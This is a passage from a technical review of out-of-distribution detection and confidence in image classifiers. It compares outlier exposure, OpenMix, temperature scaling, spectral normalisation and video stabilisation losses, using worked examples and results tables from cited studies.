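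These figures also show how the MSP can improve without any better recognition of unfamiliar images. If *a* is the accuracy, the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of the first two rows:

AUROC = *a* · (correct against unfamiliar) + (1 − *a*) · (wrong against unfamiliar)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while the values in the table stay the same, the AUROC of the MSP rises by a tenth of the difference between 90.72 and 67.70, or 2.3 points. KNN gains 0.5 points and GRAM gains nothing. A correlation between accuracy and MSP-based detection, such as the one Galil et al. found, will therefore partly reflect this effect.

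A change in the mix of easy and difficult images can't explain everything, though. The AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from correctly labelled normal ones rose and then fell with accuracy, as did the AUROC for wrongly labelled ones. Both would have stayed flat if accuracy changed only the mix. Networks that did well on one measure usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.87. The two AUROCs usually differed by about ten points, but they were about equal for networks trained with MixUp or CutMix.

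### Why earlier studies disagree

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained networks on partly wrong labels and found that out-of-distribution detection was strongly correlated with accuracy. Their result fits the rising part of the curve. Wrong labels push accuracy below what ordinary training achieves, and correcting them restores it. Adding MixUp to a classifier with clean labels is different because it alters logits that already worked well for detection.

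The two studies still disagree about the role of correctly classified images. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors found that these images accounted for almost all of the correlation between accuracy and detection. Krumpl and colleagues found only a weak or insignificant relationship, whether they looked at correctly classified images, misclassified ones or both together. The label-noise study used small datasets and several architectures, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

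Wang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper that supported the optimistic view, report a positive relation on small datasets and a negative one on large ones. The negative relation agrees with the falling part of the curve, but it is weak support. They state it in a single sentence without a coefficient, and the plot that follows compares two kinds of detection and doesn't include accuracy. They also compared only a few training methods, including outlier exposure, which is designed to change detection.

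The researchers' own CIFAR-10 results don't clearly show the positive relation either. Of three training methods, standard training had the highest accuracy, 95.45%, but the lowest AUROC with the energy score, 94.53%. Outlier exposure had 94.16% accuracy and 98.57% AUROC, and a method designed to recognise new classes had 91.02% accuracy and 95.18% AUROC. When training methods differ this much in purpose, the relation between accuracy and detection depends largely on which methods they chose to include.

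### No detector suits every network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in AUROC each factor accounted for. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. The choice of network alone accounted for 10% and the choice of detector alone for 7%, but the interaction between the two accounted for 21%.

An interaction is the variation in performance that remains after accounting for the average performance of each network and each detector. Suppose one detector reaches an AUROC of 90% on a standard network and 70% on a MixUp network, while another reaches 80% on both. Both detectors average 80%, but the first is the better choice for the standard network and the second for the MixUp network.

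With 1,176 combinations of network and detector, random variation alone would produce some interaction. Judging by the variation the analysis leaves unexplained, chance would account for about 2.5 of the interaction's 21 percentage points. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the unfamiliar images closest to ImageNet, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

Several detectors, including SCALE, ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the baseline network, the kind on which researchers usually develop and test such methods. SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.15, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and scored on average only 1.74 points below its baseline result. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature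 statistics, or testing several detectors on the network in question.

Such a test requires examples of unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to avoid needing them by using the network itself to predict which detectors will suit it. They measure its neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained classifiers to gather the features of each class around one point and spread those points evenly. Across the three training methods they compared, networks with similar feature geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. The link remained after they controlled for performance on normal data, which supports the view that accuracy doesn't measure something important about the features.

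They then trained a simple predictor on eight such measurements from one architecture, VGG-13, and used it to recommend detectors for another, ResNet-18. The best detector on the recommended list came closer to the best available one than any single fixed detector did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the list because it counts whichever recommended detector turned out best, but a developer would still have to pick one. A longer list also has a better chance of containing a good detector.

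Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved detection, which complicates the idea that compressed features harm it. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on what gets compressed. Pulling the images of each class together leaves more empty space between classes, where unfamiliar images can stand out, while shrinking the whole feature space pushes normal and unfamiliar images closer together.

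### What a single architecture can't show

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks with the same architecture. This lets them attribute differences to training, but they cannot test whether using a larger network, a common way to raise accuracy, also improves detection. The correlations that Vaze, Galil and their co-authors found may partly reflect a real benefit of greater capacity. Li and colleagues found such a benefit for their oracle, whose error on unfamiliar images shrank slowly as models grew.

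It also cannot show how far the results apply to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Krumpl and colleagues report that a preliminary test on transformers agreed with their main findings, but they did not study the interaction with detectors in the same detail. They also note that transformers often detect unfamiliar images less well than their higher accuracy would suggest, perhaps because researchers have designed most detectors around convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best detectors differed by architecture. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for unfamiliar images close to the normal ones, and distance-based scores became more competitive for those further away. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an image's features a model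 of the normal data failed to reconstruct.

The 56 networks also came from existing collections, with one network per recipe. The TorchVision 2 recipe changes several parts of training at once, so it is unclear which change lowered its AUROC. Finding out would require adding MixUp, CutMix, softer labels and longer training one at a time, with several runs of each, and then repeating the experiment on other architectures and datasets.

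## What happens to confidence on normal data?

Retraining can make a network's confidence less useful without reducing its clean accuracy. Many systems use that confidence to make decisions, such as sending an image to a person when the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low. Such a system needs the network to give correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. If the system also treats the MSP as the probability that a prediction is correct, about 90% of predictions with an MSP of 0.9 need to be correct.

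### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of outputs with similar confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin.

Suppose a model labels 100 normal images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and labels 57 of those correctly, which is exactly 95%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.80 but gets only 28 right, or 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. Two other models could give the same 100 labels with different confidence:

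| Model | Confidence on the 60 images | Confidence on the 40 images | ECE | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Underconfident | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Constant | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |

The original, underconfident and constant models are all 85% accurate. The underconfident model is badly calibrated, but its confidence scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones just as reliably as the original's do. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find mistakes because it is the same for every output.

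### Outlier exposure and the network's own mistakes

In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether outlier exposure (OE) makes a network's confidence better at separating correct labels from wrong ones on normal images. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without 300,000 web images as outliers, and used the common loss weight of λ = 0.5. Each cell below gives the failure AUROC and, in brackets, the share of wrong labels accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones.

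| Normal data | Network | Standard | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.13 (43.3) | 90.02 (46.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 93.14 (30.2) | 93.09 (38.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.14 (38.6) | 91.44 (45.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 84.91 (65.7) | 83.81 (71.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 88.50 (56.6) | 86.36 (63.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.20 (62.8) | 84.25 (70.4) |

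On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC changed by an amount well within the variation between runs. On the other four networks, it fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The share of wrong labels accepted rose on all six networks, by 3.6 to 8.6 points.

The wide residual network on CIFAR-10 had the largest of these increases and the smallest change in AUROC. The standard version made about 409 errors on the 10,000 test images and accepted 123 of those errors. With the same number of errors, the outlier exposure (OE) version would accept 159. Unlike the AUROC, the acceptance threshold depends on the correct outputs with the lowest confidence. OE therefore seems to have done harm mainly by giving a minority of correct labels very low confidence.

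Zhu and colleagues also tracked this network's average confidence on correctly labelled images and found it clearly lower with outlier exposure. They call the result underconfident, but the drop alone doesn't show whether calibration on normal data got better or worse. Standard networks are often overconfident, and lowering their confidence improves calibration until confidence falls below accuracy.

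Replacing the MSP with a score designed for detection can hurt failure prediction too, even without retraining. On the standard wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC was 93.14% with the MSP, 90.47% with the energy score and 74.70% with ODIN. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many popular methods for detection or calibration hindered failure prediction, whether they were applied during or after training. A developer who adds a post-hoc detector can still use the MSP to look for errors, but retraining changes the MSP itself.

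### Why correct and wrong outputs overlap more

An even drop in confidence across images does not harm the ranking, as the underconfident model in the first table shows, but a drop that is larger for some images than for others does. The more a normal image resembles the outliers, the more outlier exposure pushes the model's output for it towards uniform, even for an ideal learner.

Suppose a model with ten classes is given two images. The first clearly shows a car, with a true probability of 0.95, but its unusual background makes it resemble many outliers. The best output under outlier exposure therefore gives the true probabilities a weight of only 0.6 and the uniform distribution a weight of 0.4, so the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. The second image could be a car or a truck, with a true probability of 0.70 for car, but it doesn't resemble the outliers, so its true probabilities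 get a weight of 0.95 and its confidence is 0.67. The ambiguous image gets higher confidence than the clear one, although its label is six times as likely to be wrong. This would produce the pattern in the experiment, where some correct labels ended up with very low confidence.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in the network's features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class centres, and found that outlier exposure lowered this ratio. The extra space between tighter classes can help with unfamiliar images. But a misclassified normal image already lies close to the correctly classified images of the class it was mistaken for, and compressing the class makes them harder to separate. The evidence is a correlation across several training methods, so it doesn't prove that compression causes the difficulty in separating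 them.

A less extreme target for outliers might reduce the problem. *AOE* replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction for each outlier, softened by a learned temperature. The paper argues for this target in terms of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it should also lower confidence less on normal images that resemble the outliers.

### How OpenMix uses outliers

OpenMix, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, drops the uniform target. It adds an extra class for outliers and blends each outlier with a normal image. A blend of 60% car image and 40% outlier gets a label of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for the extra class. The proportions are random but usually close to half and half. The network trains on these blends and on the normal images, which keep their original labels. At test time, it picks its label from the known classes only and uses the highest of their probabilities as its confidence.

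Standard training provides few examples in the regions between and around the classes, so a network can be very confident there without penalty. The blends fill some of those regions, and training on their labels makes the network less certain there. Clear normal images still have a target of 1 for the correct class, so the loss does not directly encourage lower confidence on them.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately. These are the results for the wide residual network, with accuracy first, then failure AUROC, and the share of wrong labels accepted in brackets:

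| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.91, 93.14 (30.2) | 80.76, 88.50 (56.6) |
| Extra class, unblended outliers | 95.62, 93.95 (30.1) | 78.69, 88.08 (60.2) |
| Blended outliers, uniform target | 95.77, 90.71 (49.7) | 80.12, 86.24 (64.7) |
| OpenMix | 97.16, 94.81 (22.1) | 82.63, 89.06 (55.0) |

Blending outliers while keeping a uniform target lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.14 points, but the share of wrong labels accepted rose from 30% to 50%. The same blends with an extra class had the opposite effect, which is good evidence that the uniform target causes the harm.

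Across all six combinations of network and dataset, OpenMix raised failure AUROC by 0.4 to 2.0 points over standard training and accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Much of the accuracy gain may come from blending rather than from the outliers. RegMixup, which blends normal images together, reached 97.10% accuracy with the same network on CIFAR-10, but its failure AUROC of 92.31% was lower than that of standard training.

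OpenMix improves detection of unfamiliar images less than outlier exposure does. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for unfamiliar images was 92.32% with standard training, 98.59% with outlier exposure and 96.92% with OpenMix. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, the three figures were 74.21%, 86.33% and 75.95%, and using the energy score on the standard network gave 76.43%. Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a unified method for both kinds of failure, which is a fair description of the wide network's results but overstates those for ResNet110.

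### Calibration gains on mixed test data

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that outlier exposure improves calibration. They measured root mean square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging and so penalises large gaps more. With outlier exposure, this error fell from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

This doesn't contradict the OpenMix results, because half of the test images were unfamiliar and counted as errors whatever label they got. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) also evaluates calibration on a mixture of normal and unfamiliar inputs. Calibration can improve on such a mixture while getting worse on normal images. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on normal images, and its average confidence is 0.95 on normal images and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. With one bin for each group, the ECE is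 half of 0 plus half of 0.75, or 0.375. If retraining lowers the two confidences to 0.85 and 0.30, the ECE falls to 0.20, although the gap between accuracy and confidence on normal images has grown from 0 to 0.10.

Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that training from scratch with outliers gives better calibration than fine-tuning with them. But the calibration errors they report are identical to the false alarm rates of the same two networks, which is probably a copying mistake.

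Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to control confidence on normal data during training. They first trained the network normally and recorded its training accuracy. Then they fine-tuned it with outliers and a penalty on the squared difference between that accuracy and the average confidence on normal training images. The penalty limits overall underconfidence, but the constant model in the first table would incur no penalty if its training accuracy were 85%. Networks also tend to be more accurate on their training images than on new ones, so the target may be too high for test data.

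### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Developers choose T on held-out normal images, usually to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A value below 1 raises confidence, a value above 1 lowers it, and the top label never changes.

If the underconfident model in the first table has two classes, T = 0.373 raises its confidences from 0.75 and 0.60 to about 0.95 and 0.75. The ECE drops from 0.16 to 0.02, which is better than the original model's. The failure AUROC stays at 0.74 because confidence with two classes depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same positive number doesn't change their order. No choice of T can therefore improve how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

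With three or more classes, the order can change because confidence depends on several gaps at once:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −3 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 5, 3.4, 3.4 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

At T = 1, the image with two moderately close rivals to its top class has lower confidence than the image with one very close rival. Lowering T quickly shrinks the influence of both moderately close rivals, so the first image becomes the more confident one. This reversal can't happen if one image's top logit leads each of its rivals, ranked from closest to furthest, by at least as much as the other image's top logit leads the rival of the same rank. The image with the larger or equal leads is then at least as confident at every T.

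Temperature scaling can correct a general loss of confidence after outlier exposure, but it does little to reduce the overlap in confidence between correct and wrong outputs. It applies the same temperature to every image, so it can't raise confidence only for the clear images that look like outliers.

### Separate scores for errors and unfamiliar inputs

A system can use separate scores for confidence on normal data and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, left the original classifier unchanged and trained a linear detector on its last hidden features and sorted softmax outputs. The detector separated correctly labelled images from a pool of misclassified, unfamiliar, corrupted and adversarial ones with an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. However, they trained it on examples of each kind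 of failure, which a developer may not have. The CIFAR-10 network also misclassified only 475 test images, so the pooled AUROC may be a poor measure of how well the detector catches ordinary mistakes.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores and accepts a label only if both pass their separate thresholds. The result is summarised with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted labels that are correct and the share of normal images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with unfamiliar images that clearly differed from the normal ones, the best F1 was 57.03% with the MSP alone, 46.09% with GRAM alone and 59.16% with both. The MSP makes up for GRAM's failure to detect the network's own mistakes. When the unfamiliar images resembled the normal ones, adding any of the detectors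 raised the F1 by at most 0.25 points.

The best F1 with two thresholds can never be lower than with one, since a developer can set one of them to accept everything. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds on one set of unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10, and tested them on another, handwritten digits. The F1 was 24.4% with the MSP, 24.9% with ReAct and 26.0% with both. Thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have given 31.9% with both, which is 5.9 points higher, whereas using both scores instead of one added at most 1.6 points.

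The same study compared training methods on CIFAR-100, and again higher accuracy did not guarantee more useful confidence. CutMix raised accuracy from 77.32% to 77.81% and improved the detection of handwritten digits with one of the scores, but it worsened the risk-coverage result on normal images. SURE+ gave the best results. It combines two kinds of image blending, an optimiser that favours stable solutions, and an average of the network's weights over training. It reached 81.66% accuracy, and with the MSP alone its F1 rose from 57.03% to 61.35% on clearly different images and from 67.42% to 70.67% on similar ones. None of the networks compared were trained on auxiliary outliers, so it remains unclear whether a second score can make up for the damage that outlier exposure does to the ranking.

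## Do sensitive features make outputs unstable?

Li and colleagues trained a network on cats but not dogs, and it gave the two animals overlapping features. This is called feature collapse, where a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a known class because the difference between them did not help classification.

One remedy is to make the features respond to every change in the input. But such features might also respond to sensor noise or small differences between video frames, so methods that do this also limit how strongly the features can respond.

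### A lower and an upper bound on sensitivity

The formal condition is called bi-Lipschitz. As Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) define it in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, a function f must satisfy, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants and the double bars measure distance. The lower bound prevents collapse, because different inputs must get different features. The upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

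Suppose each input is a single number, with class A at −1, class B at 1 and an unfamiliar input at 3. A network that replaces every value above 1 with 1 separates the two classes perfectly, but it gives the unfamiliar input the same feature as class B, so no positive L₁ fits this function.

Suppose the feature is x + g(x), where g changes by at most half as much as x does. The distance between two features is then between 0.5 and 1.5 times the distance between their inputs. Class B and the unfamiliar input are 2 apart, so their features are between 1 and 3 apart. Noise of size 0.1 moves a feature by between 0.05 and 0.15. If an image's feature is 0.6 from the boundary between the classes, the label can't change until the input has moved by at least 0.4.

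Sensitive features therefore don't necessarily make labels unstable. They are more likely to destabilise an OOD score based on distance from the class centre, because that score can change with each small movement of the features even when the label stays the same.

The condition also depends on what counts as a small change, which methods usually measure as the distance between pixel values. Suppose a grey image has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. A crate that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 5, the square root of 100 × 0.25. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.1 moves it a distance of 10. The lower bound on how far the features move is therefore twice as large for the cloud as for the crate.

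### Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax with a learned centre for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. During training, it penalises the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, for being too large or too small. With a target gradient of 1 and a squared penalty, gradients of 0 and 2 would both receive a penalty of 1.

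Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that such a penalty doesn't guarantee any bounds for the trained network. In the one-dimensional example, the flat region lies beyond class B, where there is no training data, so a penalty computed on the training images might leave it flat.

Two other methods, SNGP and DDU, use residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x). The added x preserves differences between inputs that g might discard. Spectral normalisation limits g by capping the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

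SNGP ends in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes DDU, which keeps the ordinary softmax. After training, DDU fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats inputs whose features fall in low-density regions as unfamiliar. This density score doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so only DDU's changes to the network and its training can affect clean accuracy.

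Limiting each layer separately gives only loose control over the whole network. If g stretches differences by at most a factor c below 1, the layer stretches them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, and these bounds multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5, the bounds for ten layers are about 0.001 and 58. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also fitted the line y = 50x with a spectrally normalised network, but succeeded only when they set the upper bound to about 100, twice the slope of the line.

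The guarantee can also disappear. For handwritten digits, Mukhoti and colleagues set the normalisation coefficient to 3 by cross-validation. If g can stretch differences by a factor of 3, then 1 − c is negative and the formula no longer rules out collapse, so any benefit at that setting has to be shown by experiment.

### Results with and without the constraint

Mukhoti and colleagues trained two architectures, a wide residual network and VGG-16, with and without spectral normalisation, and averaged the results over 25 runs. Only the wide residual network has residual connections. All rows use feature density as the OOD score. They measured calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling.

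| Normal data | Network | Spectral normalisation | Clean accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | No | 95.98% | 0.85% | 96.08% | 90.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | Yes | 95.97% | 0.85% | 97.86% | 91.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | No | 80.26% | 4.62% | 87.54% | 78.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | Yes | 80.98% | 4.10% | 87.53% | 83.13% |
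| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | No | 93.63% | 1.64% | 89.25% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | Yes | 93.62% | 1.78% | 89.62% | 86.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | No | 73.48% | 4.46% | 75.65% | 74.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | Yes | 73.58% | 4.32% | 75.99% | 74.06% |

Spectral normalisation didn't meaningfully reduce clean accuracy in any of these comparisons, and it raised accuracy by 0.72 points for the wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Its effect on detection ranged from almost nothing for VGG-16 to a gain of 5 points.

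Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more than the normalisation. Even without normalisation, the wide residual network's AUROC was 4 to 12 points higher than VGG-16's. But the two architectures differ in other ways, and VGG-16 is less accurate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections.

The evidence on DUQ and SNGP is weaker because Mukhoti and colleagues didn't test either without its constraint, and they trained both with different recipes from the standard network's. With the wide residual architecture on CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.6% accuracy and an ECE of 1.55%, both worse than the standard network's. SNGP matched the standard network's accuracy at 96.04%, but its ECE was higher, at 1.8%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, SNGP's accuracy was 74.73%, against 77.91% for standard training. These differences may come from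 the training recipes, the output layers or the constraints.

### Where the constraint stops helping

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these methods' uncertainty scores also identify wrong predictions when conditions change. They used corrupted CIFAR images, corrupted street photographs from Cityscapes, and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with rain and fading light. Each cell below gives accuracy or mIoU on clean data, followed in brackets by the failure AUROC across all levels of change, including none.

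| Method | CIFAR-10 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 88.2% (78.2%) | 50.3% (81.5%) | 42.2% (85.4%) |
| SNGP | 90.3% (83.3%) | 51.9% (83.3%) | 42.4% (85.3%) |
| DDU density | 88.4% (67.3%) | 50.5% (73.1%) | 40.8% (46.7%) |
| Ensemble of networks | 91.0% (85.0%) | 52.5% (83.5%) | 42.8% (86.3%) |

DDU's density score was poor at finding wrong labels, and on CARLA it did worse than chance, which is a problem for anyone who uses density as a general measure of confidence. But Mukhoti and colleagues intended density only for detecting unfamiliar inputs and used the softmax to judge ambiguity in familiar ones. They also argue that one density model generally can't be best at both tasks.

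Postels and colleagues say SNGP consistently beat the standard softmax, but it was very slightly worse on CARLA. Its gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence for SNGP, because their standard ResNet-50 reached only 88.2%, while the one trained by Mukhoti and colleagues reached 95.04%. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 in both studies. Postels and colleagues blame its class centres, which became noisy with so many classes and so few images of each.

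They also varied the strength of the constraints on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. With DUQ, models with a stronger penalty tended to be worse at finding wrong labels (a correlation of −0.83). Stronger constraints showed no clear benefit in SNGP or DDU either. They suspect the cause is the use of pixel distance, which means little for images.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tests the effect of varying the parts of two related methods, NatPN and DUE. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. The constraints improved out-of-distribution detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images. They also lowered accuracy when conditions changed. For example, a network that must keep colour in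 its features can do worse on coloured digits after training on grey ones.

Better pretraining had a larger and more useful effect. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained NatPN on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.3% to 84.2% and its average detection score from 76.9% to 89.1%. The choice of prior, which sets the model's default uncertainty before it sees data, made little difference.

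A developer can also look for usable features in an existing network. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) starts from the idea that collapse may occur only in the later layers. For each layer, they measure how much of the variation in features lies within classes and how accurately the nearest class centre predicts the label. They choose the most accurate layer in which more than 20% of the variation is within classes, then fit an uncertainty model to its features. They report that this matches or exceeds methods that require retraining. Clean accuracy stays the same if the system keeps the original network's predicted labels.

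### Measuring output stability

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes after a small alteration, such as slight noise. The accuracy figures above don't measure it. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and noise makes five correct labels wrong and five wrong labels correct. Accuracy is still 90%, but the flip rate is 10%. An attacker who chose the worst alteration could cause more flips.

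Outputs can also change when a developer retrains the model. Disagreement is the share of inputs that two networks label differently when they are trained in the same way from different random starting weights. On a set of 100 images, two networks that are each 90% accurate could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 20.

Disagreement between networks is a fault on normal images, but it can help detect unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues show that retrained networks may give the same unfamiliar input very different confidence. Suppose one network gives an image a 99% probability of being a car, and another gives it a 99% probability of being a truck. Their average is 50% for each class. The entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of this average is 0.69, while each network's own entropy is 0.06. The difference of 0.64 (from unrounded values) can serve as an OOD score. If both networks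 had given 50% to each class, as they might for an ambiguous normal image, the difference would be 0.

*Instant Video Models* (Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues, 2025) measures instability in video as the distance between a model's outputs for successive frames. For segmentation, this distance is the share of pixels whose label changes from one frame to the next. Some labels should change because cars and cameras move, so the ideal value isn't zero. Comparing the changes in the predicted labels with those in the true labels would separate flicker from motion.

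The OOD flag's stability needs to be measured separately from the label's, because the flag can switch while the label stays the same. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, scores of 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 in four consecutive frames switch the flag three times.

### Training for stability without erasing real change

A network could avoid flicker completely by repeating its first output forever. Dutson and colleagues therefore combine accuracy and stability in one loss. For a clip of τ frames with true outputs y and predicted outputs ŷ, the loss is

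Σ d(ŷₜ, yₜ) + λ · Σ d(ŷₜ, ŷₜ₊₁)

The first sum covers all τ frames, and the second covers all τ − 1 pairs of neighbouring frames. The function d measures distance, and λ is now the weight on stability.

Suppose the output is 1 when an object is present and 0 when it is absent. In a three-frame clip, the loss compares following the truth with always answering 0 as follows:

| True outputs | Loss for following the truth | Loss for always answering 0 |
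|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2λ | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | λ | 2 |

If λ is above 1/2, the model gets a lower loss by ignoring an object that appears for one frame, and if λ is above 2, by ignoring even the object that stays.

Dutson and colleagues prove general versions of both limits. Below λ = 1/2, the true outputs always have the lowest loss, so a perfect predictor gains nothing by smoothing. Above λ = τ − 1, if the first output is fixed, repeating it throughout the clip gives the lowest loss, whatever happens in the scene. Between these limits, the outputs with the lowest loss depend on the video. In the 0-or-1 example, ignoring an object that appears for n frames in the middle of a clip gives a lower loss once λ exceeds n/2.

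The limit of 1/2 on λ doesn't protect an imperfect predictor in the same way. Suppose a network assigns probability p to an object being present in a single frame, and outputs 0 for the frames before and after. Answering 1 has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 2λ, while answering 0 has an expected loss of p. The network should therefore answer 1 only if p is above 1/2 + λ. At λ = 0.4, which is within the safe range, it should report the object only if p is above 0.9.

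Dutson and colleagues stabilise an existing network by adding small modules that blend current features with those from earlier frames, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. If a module gives the current frame a weight of 0.2, the blended value of a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 is 0.2 in the first frame and passes 0.5 only in the fourth. A learned controller adjusts this weight so that the blended features can follow real changes faster.

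In a test of a segmenter on video from a computer game, with λ = 0.4, the share of pixels that changed label between frames fell from 7.9% to 5.9%, while mIoU rose from 40.6% to 41.1%. The proof doesn't cover this experiment, because cross-entropy, the distance used, doesn't meet its conditions.

In one image-enhancement test, raising the weight λ from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the change between frames by 22% but lowered image quality by 1.3 decibels. With eight-frame clips and λ = 8, just above the upper limit of 7, the outputs became almost constant.

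### Does training for sensitivity cause flicker?

The link between training for OOD sensitivity and flicker in video is an inference, because Mukhoti, Postels, Charpentier and their co-authors evaluated outputs one image at a time, and Dutson and colleagues didn't train their networks to detect OOD inputs.

The evidence is firmer for still images with added noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, noise lowered accuracy by 23.5 points after outlier exposure, so the predicted label must have changed for at least 23.5% of the images. The original network lost only 8.8 points. Its flip rate could be at most 16.5%, even if noise corrected every image the network had first misclassified. Outlier exposure therefore increased the flip rate in that experiment.

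This result doesn't carry over directly to spectral normalisation because, unlike outlier exposure, it limits how strongly features react. Added noise also doesn't reproduce all the differences between video frames, which include motion and changes in light.

A direct test would run the same network on the same ordinary video before and after sensitivity training, and count the changes in its predicted labels and OOD flag that don't correspond to changes in the true labels. If only the flag flickers, a developer could smooth the OOD score and leave the labels alone, or compute the score in a separate decoder. But smoothing the score can hide real objects, just as smoothing the labels can, because a crate visible for only one frame can look just like flicker.

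## What is lost in fog, noise and other changed conditions?

A network that has learned to be uncertain about new objects may also become uncertain about known objects in bad conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared seven ways of training for out-of-distribution detection, using the same wide residual network and averaging results over five runs. In this comparison, the CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure lost almost no accuracy on clean images but nearly 15 points under noise.

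### Seven training methods under noise

The noise is Gaussian. "Accepted" is the share of unfamiliar images that the model accepts (FPR95), so lower is better. All outliers come from a downsampled version of ImageNet. A prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. WOODS is designed to learn from unlabelled images, SCONE adds a margin to WOODS, and decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) raises only one kind of uncertainty.

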